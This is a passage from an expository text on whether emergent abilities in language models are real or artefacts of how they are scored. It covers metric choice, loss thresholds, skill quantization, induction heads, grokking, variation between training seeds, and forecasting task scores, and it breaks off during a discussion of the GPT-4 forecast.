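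Multiple-choice questions need a different version of the argument, since the answer is usually a single letter. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one a probability p of 0.30, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The usual grading gives these models scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, while their squared error, (1 − p)², falls steadily from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous underlying score and the benchmark measures only how often that score exceeds a threshold. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this with an athlete training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises gradually over months of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short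 part of that time.

### How a small test hides low scores

A test with 100 questions cannot record a score between 0% and 1%. If a model can solve one problem in 500, it has an 82% chance of scoring zero on that test. On 10,000 problems, the same model would get about 20 right. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test. It matters most for metrics that give credit only when the whole answer is correct, because weak models score close to zero on them.

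A BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues classed as emergent, has only 32 questions, so each answer is worth about three percentage points. With so few questions, luck could explain some of what looks like a flat line followed by a rise.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

If the argument is right, changing only the metric should remove the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 models OpenAI then offered to outside users. These had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers.

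When only exact answers counted, the models' scores showed the familiar jump for answers of four or five digits. The same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. Longer answers lowered the edit-distance score roughly in proportion to their length, as the formula predicts.

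They also generated more test problems and went back to counting exact answers. Every model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, again as p^L implies. This result is harder to dismiss than the edit-distance result because it uses the original metric.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is off by 7,000 and an answer of 9725 is off by 1, but both have the same edit distance because each has one wrong digit. This matters less if the aim is only to find out whether the outputs change suddenly. But a model can also reduce its edit distance without learning to add, by learning that such answers usually have four or five digits, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that skill at addition grew smoothly.

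Berti and colleagues object that the second experiment's chart shows accuracy on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as a rise from 10% to 100%. They argue that the scale hides a jump that is still there, from under 10% to nearly 100%. They are right for someone using the model, but the logarithmic scale is more useful for someone trying to foresee the jump, because it makes early progress visible.

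The experiment includes no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap that contains most of the improvement, so its four points can look like a smooth curve whatever happens between them. Berti and colleagues also note that the claimed match between the formula and the results was judged by eye, without a statistical test.

One can also run the formula backwards on GPT-3's three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If an answer has four digits and each counts as a token, the chance of getting each digit right must have risen from 53% to 95%, so the loss per digit fell about elevenfold, from 0.63 to 0.06. For the same growth in size, the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula shrinks only about 2.4-fold. The calculation is rough, since errors cluster and GPT-3 may process several digits as one token. Still,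 it suggests that exact-match scoring exaggerates the jump but doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-3 improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

### Which metrics show jumps in BIG-Bench

Several models with claimed emergent abilities, such as PaLM and Gopher, were private, so the researchers could not rescore the models' outputs and instead analysed published BIG-Bench results. Jumps that reflect real changes in ability should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps caused by scoring should be concentrated in a few metrics.

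The jumps were concentrated in a few metrics. The analysis used the breakthroughness formula, which it called the "emergence score", and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. A high score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also used Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. These appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of them. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice question full credit or none. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that such metrics are "very harsh judges".

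The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. If it uses them for most tasks, most jumps would appear under them even if scoring made no difference. Better evidence that the jumps come from scoring is that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and a jump under one is usually missing under the others.

Berti and colleagues dispute the threshold for a jump, saying that the analysis counted only emergence scores above 100 and that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. Schaeffer and colleagues do not mention the figure of 100 where they describe the test. A lower cut-off would find more jumps but also let in more noise. In Berti and colleagues' own example, the last of four models leaps from 20% to 90%, yet the score is only 8.5, too low even for the looser cut-off, so the formula is a bigger problem than the choice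 of cut-off. Wei's list, made by hand without the formula, still points to the same few metrics.

BIG-Bench had published enough detail on LaMDA for Schaeffer and colleagues to rescore its answers with a different metric. They replaced the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, and reported that the jumps vanished on four tasks. Berti and colleagues observe that one of the four, on Swahili proverbs, hadn't shown a jump under the original metric.

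Jumps on BIG-Bench also call for caution because there are so many places to look for them. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though they put the total at about a million. Among that many noisy curves, a few will rise suddenly by chance.

### Jumps made on purpose

Researchers had not reported sudden new abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some by choosing suitable metrics. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off. With the right cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly, and the curve resembled a published one for a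 BIG-Bench task about chemical elements.

The researchers did something similar with transformers trained to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy per character rose gradually with size, but when they gave credit only for classifying a whole series correctly, the curve had a jump like the one for GPT-3 on MMLU. A third family of networks, trained on handwritten digits, behaved the same way, especially when the chart included only a few sizes.

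These experiments prove that a metric alone can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced the published jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper means that language models cannot have such abilities.

### What the loss had already shown

A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance stayed near chance up to about 27 billion parameters and then rose. On all six, the loss on the correct answers fell as the models grew, even while performance stayed near chance. This supports the metric argument, since it shows the models were improving in some respect before their scores rose.

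But the loss did not always fall smoothly. On three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, Wei and colleagues report an "elbow" in the loss at the size where accuracy rose sharply. Replying to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei stresses that the bend is clearest for transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The metric argument assumes that loss falls smoothly, which it doesn't on a task like that.

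On the other three tasks, which were multiple choice, the loss fell for wrong options as well as right ones. Suppose one model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 99%, leaving 1% for the other. Its average loss on the right option is 2.31. A second model gives each option 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The second model's loss is more than two thirds lower, but neither model can tell which option is right. A falling loss on such questions may mean only that larger models assign less extreme probabilities. In the LaMDA results, the losses for right and wrong options eventually separated, and performance rose substantially at that point.

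Wei and colleagues had also tried metrics that give partial credit. On three tasks that called for a written answer, the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an output's words with those of a reference text. Berti and colleagues take results like these as evidence that some jumps remain under continuous scoring.

A metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. BLEU multiplies together the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that even a three-word output identical to the reference scores zero, because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, small changes in the error rate per token caused sharp changes in both BLEU and a version of ROUGE. Jumps under these metrics are therefore weak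 evidence against the argument that jumps come from scoring. The bend in the loss is much stronger evidence against it, because the way the loss is calculated should not produce a bend.

The explanation can't account for some curves. Wei points to U-shaped scaling, where performance falls before it suddenly rises. Since p^L always increases when p does, steady improvement in p can't produce a decline.

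### When only the whole answer counts

Wei's main reply is that people often want exact answers. A person who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help anyone judge whether the model can add. He also thinks benchmarks should measure the behaviour people care about, because benchmarks influence what researchers try to improve.

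This is persuasive for arithmetic, and more so for long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. The improvement per step is less than one percentage point, but for the person who assigned the job, the model has gone from unreliable to useful. The metric argument explains that change, but calling it a mirage would be misleading.

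In other tasks, an imperfect answer is still useful, such as a translation with one clumsy phrase or a summary that omits a minor point. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people value, and say they know of no study of whether human judgements change abruptly as answers improve.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether the models' outputs change suddenly, while Wei asks whether their usefulness does. On the same task, usefulness can jump even though the outputs change gradually. Wei concedes that a smooth "surrogate" metric would be very significant if developers could use it to predict the score they want, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

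### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du and colleagues looked for abilities that appear suddenly under any metric. They plotted performance against pretraining loss rather than model size, and trained all their models with the same architecture on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens.

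On eight of twelve tasks, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. These included tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems, counted once in English and once in Chinese. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. The 28 smaller models never did better than chance on them, so the evidence for the threshold comes from the three main runs.

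On this basis, Du and colleagues propose a new definition that counts an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. An ability can meet this definition without a sudden jump in performance. In their results, performance starts to improve once the loss falls below 2.2, and they describe the rise from there as gradual.

The reading test RACE and the exam MMLU both consist of multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, and both are scored by accuracy. Yet in the study, performance on RACE improved from the start while performance on MMLU stayed flat, a difference the metric cannot explain. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because it requires broader knowledge than finding answers in a given passage.

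The researchers then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and concluded that the threshold remained. They scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, after the model had written out its reasoning. For those problems, p^L could still explain the flat part of the curve, because a model has many chances to make a mistake in a long solution.

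### Why the Brier result needs care

For a question with several options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. This score improved while the loss was still above 2.2, which contradicts the simple version of Du and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that this early improvement doesn't count.

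Du and colleagues reason from two models that ignore the question. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always answers A with complete confidence is right a quarter of the time, for a score of 0, and wrong the rest of the time, for a score of 2. Its average is 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Moving from the first to the second halves the Brier score, but the model has learned only to stop being confident. They therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing and disregard improvements while the score is still above it.

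The point about false confidence is sound, but the rule goes too far, because an overconfident model can score above 0.75 and still do better than guessing. A model that always puts 100% on one option and is right 40% of the time beats guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Yet its Brier score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, far worse than the 0.75 it would get by giving all four options equal probability. The conclusion that the early models were guessing therefore depends on the other two metrics, accuracy and the probability of the correct option, which also stayed flat until the threshold.

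Du and colleagues use the same baseline to challenge the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, because the scores on the chart would otherwise be too low for such a small model. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and the smooth curves would show the smaller models approaching those scores and only the largest LaMDA model beating them. This argument depends on a guess about how the chart was made, so it weakens the LaMDA result without refuting it.

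Havlík reads the exchange as having shifted from whether a metric is continuous to how to interpret it against a baseline suited to the task. That seems right, and it leaves both sides with a difficulty. A smooth metric can improve for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the model's confidence becoming better calibrated, but discarding all improvement below some baseline puts a threshold back into the measurement.

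### How far loss thresholds apply

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues say that losses from models with different training data are not directly comparable, so other developers can't use 2.2 as the threshold for their own models. They checked two other families of models, LLaMA and Pythia, and found that loss predicted performance there too. They couldn't test the threshold with either family, though, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or the mathematics problems, and Meta had not released LLaMA models from earlier stages of training.

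Loss can also be a poor guide to a model's abilities when the data changes. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on downstream tasks.

Later research strengthens the case that some changes are sharp even under continuous metrics. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, also in the survey, models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into a large collection of web text. The loss itself changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies. Differences between training runs that vary only in random starting conditions also remain visible under a per-token loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites sharp changes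 in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations. Many of these changes occur within a single training run rather than between finished models of different sizes.

### Smooth curves and useful forecasts

A score that stays near zero and then rises sharply is weak evidence of a sudden change in the models if the test requires exact answers, has few questions, and covers few model sizes. Many of the best-known examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic, fit this description. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists what anyone claiming a sudden new ability should now check: results on a continuous score where one exists, results at each level of question difficulty, results with different prompts and without solved examples, and signs of progress inside the network before the visible jump. The bends in LaMDA's loss and the flat results on MMLU are harder to explain by scoring,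 though they come from few models.

Computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in one sense, because the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics, or much larger tests for anyone who prefers to score exact answers. Both would help, but per-token accuracy has to be forecast very precisely to predict success on long answers. If a developer expects a future model to get each token right 95% of the time, give or take two percentage points, the predicted success rate on 20-token answers ranges from 23% to 54%.

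The developer also has to know which tokens or steps to measure. Addition can be divided into digits, but few people could list in advance the skills needed to find a bug in a large program. Barak argues that many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require solving several smaller tasks that we may not be able to identify until we have solved the whole task. Developers might therefore forecast the loss perfectly and still not know which new tasks a model could do with ten times the compute.

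## How new abilities form while the loss falls smoothly

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave its new abilities uncertain, partly because the loss is an average over every kind of text. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, a larger model can lower the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1 while its average loss falls by only 0.004.

This explains how a large change can stay hidden in the loss, but not why the change happens or why it might be sudden. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may operate in the same model.

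### Skills learned in order of usefulness

A smooth loss curve could consist of many small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, build a theory on this idea from three assumptions:

- predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a model either has a given one or lacks it;
- some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first;
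- the usefulness of skills follows a power law, so a few help constantly and most help very rarely.

Suppose the skill ranked k-th helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on all the tokens that need the others. Adding up those shares gives approximately:

loss = a + c/n^α

Here a is the loss that would remain if the model had every skill, and c is a constant. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the formula has the same form as the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula. A model also needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and rare skills reach that minimum only in very large collections. With α = 0.4, ten times the parameters would allow ten times as many skills, but ten times the data would provide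 enough examples for only about five times as many.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an invented problem with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and supplied 100 bits, and the network had to report whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, or received more data, their average loss fell along a fairly smooth power law. But the loss on any single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks.

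The theory therefore works for data that researchers designed to fit it, but the evidence from real text is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory is consistent with this if several skills help to predict the same token. But any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small jumps, which makes the theory hard to refute, and the researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might explain the results more simply. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

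To look for the skills themselves, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. On a logarithmic chart, the group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

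If the theory is right, it explains why some BIG-Bench tasks improve steadily and others suddenly. A task that improves steadily would draw on skills that models learn at many different times, while one that improves suddenly would depend on a single skill or on several that models learn at about the same time.

The assumption that skills are independent is doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of separate skills but proposes a "Domino" model, in which some skills start to form only after others are complete. It reports that the theory of Michaud and colleagues predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory's basic idea to derive a scaling law for developers who are running out of text. Training repeatedly on the same text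 supplies no new examples of rare skills, so a larger model gains little unless it also has more distinct text.

### Abilities that combine several skills

A task may also need several skills at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with small diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. The researchers trained a model on four of them and then asked it to generate the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training picture in at least two respects.

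The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the training data, but it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour. By about the 20th pass, it could draw unseen combinations that differed from a training picture in only one way. It couldn't draw small blue triangles until around the 40th pass, when that ability appeared suddenly.

Okawa and colleagues explain the delay by multiplication. If a task needs several skills, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances for each skill. In their simplified version, a model has a fixed chance p of picking up each basic skill at every training step and never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is:

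(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p at 1%, the results are:

| Training steps | Chance of having one skill | Chance of having all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

The model has an even chance of having one skill after about 69 steps, ten skills after 269, and a hundred skills after 495. A hundred skills take less than twice as long as ten, which means many complicated abilities could appear soon after moderately complicated ones.

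This arithmetic is the same as in the formula for getting every token of an answer right, but the cause of the jump is different. With a scoring effect, the model's answer already contains correct parts that earn no credit, so a more lenient metric removes the jump. With composition, the model lacks a skill it needs. For example, a travel assistant that can read a timetable but can't add up journey times can't plan a trip with two changes, even if it gets marks for reading the timetable. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by testing each skill separately and then supplying the missing one. If the model can then do the whole task, the missing skill was the obstacle.

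The experiment with shapes does not completely separate the two causes. Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of each picture and multiplied the results, so the metric itself contained a product. When they added the results instead, progress looked smooth. The colour classifier's score is better evidence because, even on its own, it stayed low until late in training. Until then, the model could not make that triangle blue, regardless of how the researchers combined the scores. This also suggests that the jump depended as much on one late skill as on multiplication.

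The model also needed enough examples. About ten pictures were enough for it to start learning colour, but the threshold for shape was higher. This fits Michaud and colleagues' assumption that learning requires a minimum number of examples. When Okawa and colleagues repeated the work with photographs of faces, the same order of learning held only partly, and they warn against applying their results directly to large models. For language models, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Liu and others that tested copies of models saved at different points in training and found that they learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them.

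Combined skills need not lag far behind single ones. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue this from the scaling laws in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, without modelling the training process. They assume that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions closely track its excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum. Excess loss falls proportionally much more than total loss as models and their training data grow. In the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase from 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens lowers the total loss by 11% but halves the excess.

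On these assumptions, Arora and Goyal prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Ten thousand basic skills would form about 400 trillion sets of four, far more than the 1.4 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's training data. A model that is competent at even a tenth of those sets must therefore be competent at many that never appeared in its training data.

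That doesn't contradict the multiplication rule, because the two use different measures. Arora and Goyal measure competence at a single skill on texts that also require other skills, so the single-skill score already includes part of the difficulty of combining them. Their theorem is about an idealised version of text and doesn't predict sudden jumps. They think most abilities improve gradually and prefer the term "slow emergence".

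### Induction heads

Researchers can sometimes identify what forms inside the network when an ability appears. They use the word circuit for a group of components that together perform a recognisable computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), describes the best-known circuit in language models. This circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

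Suppose an article mentions someone called Orla Vint, and the name "Orla" appears again a page later. The circuit predicts the surname in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Vint" now carries the information that it came after "Orla".
2. At the second "Orla", a head in a later layer searches for an earlier token with "Orla" in its record and finds "Vint".
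3. The later head copies "Vint" forward, which raises the probability that the model predicts it next.

The later head is the induction head. It applies a general rule rather than a memorised fact, so it works even on random sequences of tokens. The researchers used such sequences to identify induction heads. The circuit needs at least two layers because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

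Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a broader measure than solving tasks from examples in a prompt. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) puts the change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The difference in loss between the two positions was below 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 afterwards. This means that the typical probability a model gave the correct token was at most 16% higher at the later position before the change, and about 49% higher afterwards.

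This transition also caused a visible bump in the training loss. Copying from earlier text helps predict so many tokens that learning to do it noticeably changes the average loss, whereas learning a skill that matters for one token in a thousand would not.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong for small models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the jump in in-context learning shifted too. When they disabled the heads in small trained models, much of the ability disappeared. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar connection on an artificial task. The network at first chose at random between two labels in its prompt, then its loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. For large models, Olsson and colleagues have mainly correlations,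 and they call their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning circumstantial.

Induction heads explain a jump during training, not a difference between small and large finished models. Every model of ordinary size goes through this jump early in training, which fits the fairly smooth improvement of in-context learning across the eight sizes of GPT-3. Induction heads don't explain why only the largest of those versions could add three-digit numbers reliably.

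### Grokking and hidden progress

In grokking, a network memorises all its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly generalises to them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during this delay in a one-layer Transformer.

Their network learned addition that wraps around at 113, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then it rose to nearly 100%.

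By studying the parameters, they found that the network had learned to add by rotation:

1. It converts each number into an angle and represents that angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these with standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w × (a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add and w is a multiple of 2π/113. This is largest when c is the right answer.
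4. It does this for five values of w, called frequencies, and adds the results. Wrong answers may come close at one frequency, but only the right answer scores highest at all five.

When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it performed slightly better than before.

This gave them two ways to measure progress that test accuracy did not reveal. They could calculate the loss using only the five frequencies, which shows how well the general method would work alone, or the loss without those frequencies, which shows how much the network relies on them. Both measures changed gradually before the jump. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large parameters, then removed the memorised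 answers. Test accuracy jumped only during this last phase, when the general method was already in place. Without a penalty of this kind, the network did not grok.

This network also comes close to meeting complexity science's stricter definition of emergence. Five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in its outputs, so a short description of a rotation replaces a long list of parameters. Few abilities of large language models have such a complete explanation.

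It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand examples for 40,000 passes, while developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times. The two measures also depend on knowing the finished method, so nobody could have used them to detect an unfamiliar ability in advance. Much of the later research studies the same kind of problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, studies a two-layer network doing addition on a circle. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes a more realistic case, in which Abramov and colleagues produced grokking by adding facts to a model's training data. The model had to answer questions that required connecting several real-world facts.

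### The same model trained from many random starts

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers that differed only in the seed, the number that sets the random starting parameters and the order of the data, and found the two clusters of outcomes mentioned earlier. Their main task was addition, with numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 digits in the test.

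At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs did well while others still failed. As size increased, the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a larger size than the first successes. This skill seems to require a minimum size, but that size can be well below the one at which a typical run acquires it.

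Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next size up. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a sudden new ability even though the odds of success rose gradually. There is a 16% chance that both succeed, 16% that both fail, and 4% that only the smaller one succeeds.

The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so the clusters are not just an effect of counting exact answers. Scale therefore changes the odds of acquiring the skill, and an individual run usually either has it or lacks it. This differs from the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues that continuous metrics should show steady improvement, and from the idea that an ability appears at one fixed size.

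Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored almost nothing because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model consistently scored around that level or above it.

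The two groups were also statistically distinct when measured by loss, while the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. But the split largely reflected whether a run had learned the answer format, rather than its knowledge of the subjects. All the runs also inherited most of their parameters from the same pretrained model. The experiment shows that chance can affect a skill in a moderately sized language model, but nobody has shown that chance explains the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM.

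A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn artificial English sentences into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. With three layers, accuracy on test sentences that distinguish the rules clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because the models consistently applied the wrong rule. The larger models were better at learning a rule, but chance still influenced which one they learned.

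### Opposite trends that cancel out

As mentioned earlier, a flat score can hide opposite trends on questions of different difficulty, a pattern that Wu and Lo found in research summarised by Berti and colleagues. Here is an invented example with four models and an exam that consists half of easy questions and half of hard ones:

| Questions | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
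| Easy | 30% | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| Hard | 24% | 14% | 19% | 30% |
| All | 27% | 27% | 27% | 45% |

Both kinds of score changed at every step. Across the first three models they moved in opposite directions, so the total stayed flat. The total jumped at the fourth model, when the scores stopped moving in opposite directions. Anyone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the first three models were equally bad and that the fourth had suddenly acquired an ability.

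This explains the shape of a curve but not why performance on some questions would get worse. A somewhat better model may learn to prefer a plausible wrong answer, as larger versions of GPT-3 did with common misconceptions. The decline may also come from chance differences between training runs. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes over which average accuracy fell as networks grew because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The runs that did succeed did not get worse.

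### Transitions in language models during training

Most of these mechanisms come from small networks and artificial tasks, so evidence of similar transitions in models trained on ordinary text is especially useful. For example, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) separated a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Michaud and colleagues predicted this pattern, although a sudden drop in one group's loss doesn't prove that everything a model learns comes in separate units.

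Research that Kendiukhov reviews found that a pretrained model learns new facts in two stages. It quickly forms a rough circuit for retrieving them, then makes that circuit more efficient without changing its structure. New facts fit into the model's circuits more easily when they relate to something it already knows, which is further evidence against treating skills as independent.

A transition may also show up in a model's output before anyone notices it in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a model with 3.6 million parameters trained to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. The numbers of real and misspelled words in its output changed abruptly at one point in training, while the loss curves showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence about larger models, because this one was tiny and started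 without any concept of a word.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues gives a clearer reason for a threshold. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. According to Berti and colleagues, when the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces the loss most, and below the threshold that is always the web text. A minimum number of examples, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, is therefore not always enough for a model to learn something. A developer who adds a small specialised collection to a large training mixture may see no benefit at one model size and a sudden benefit at the next, with no change in the data.

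## Predicting a large model's task scores from small ones

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know how well the finished model will write programs or answer exam questions, but most of the evidence available then comes from small models. Developers usually start by using an ordinary scaling law to predict the large model's loss from the planned compute. They then convert that loss into a task score using a second curve, fitted to smaller models. Researchers use the term "downstream scaling laws" for formulas that predict task scores from scale or loss.

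Suppose the loss on an exam's correct answers falls by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in compute, and the largest test run reached a loss of 1.0 and a score of 45%. A run with a hundred times the compute should reach a loss of 0.8. To turn that loss into a score, the developer has to extend the curve relating loss to score beyond the range of the test runs, so the predicted loss and the predicted score are both extrapolations. If every small model still scores at chance, as in Du and colleagues' results on MMLU, the test runs don't show how the score improves as loss falls, and the developer can't predict the score this way.

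### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model attempts each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. The forecast skipped the loss and related pass rates directly to training compute, C:

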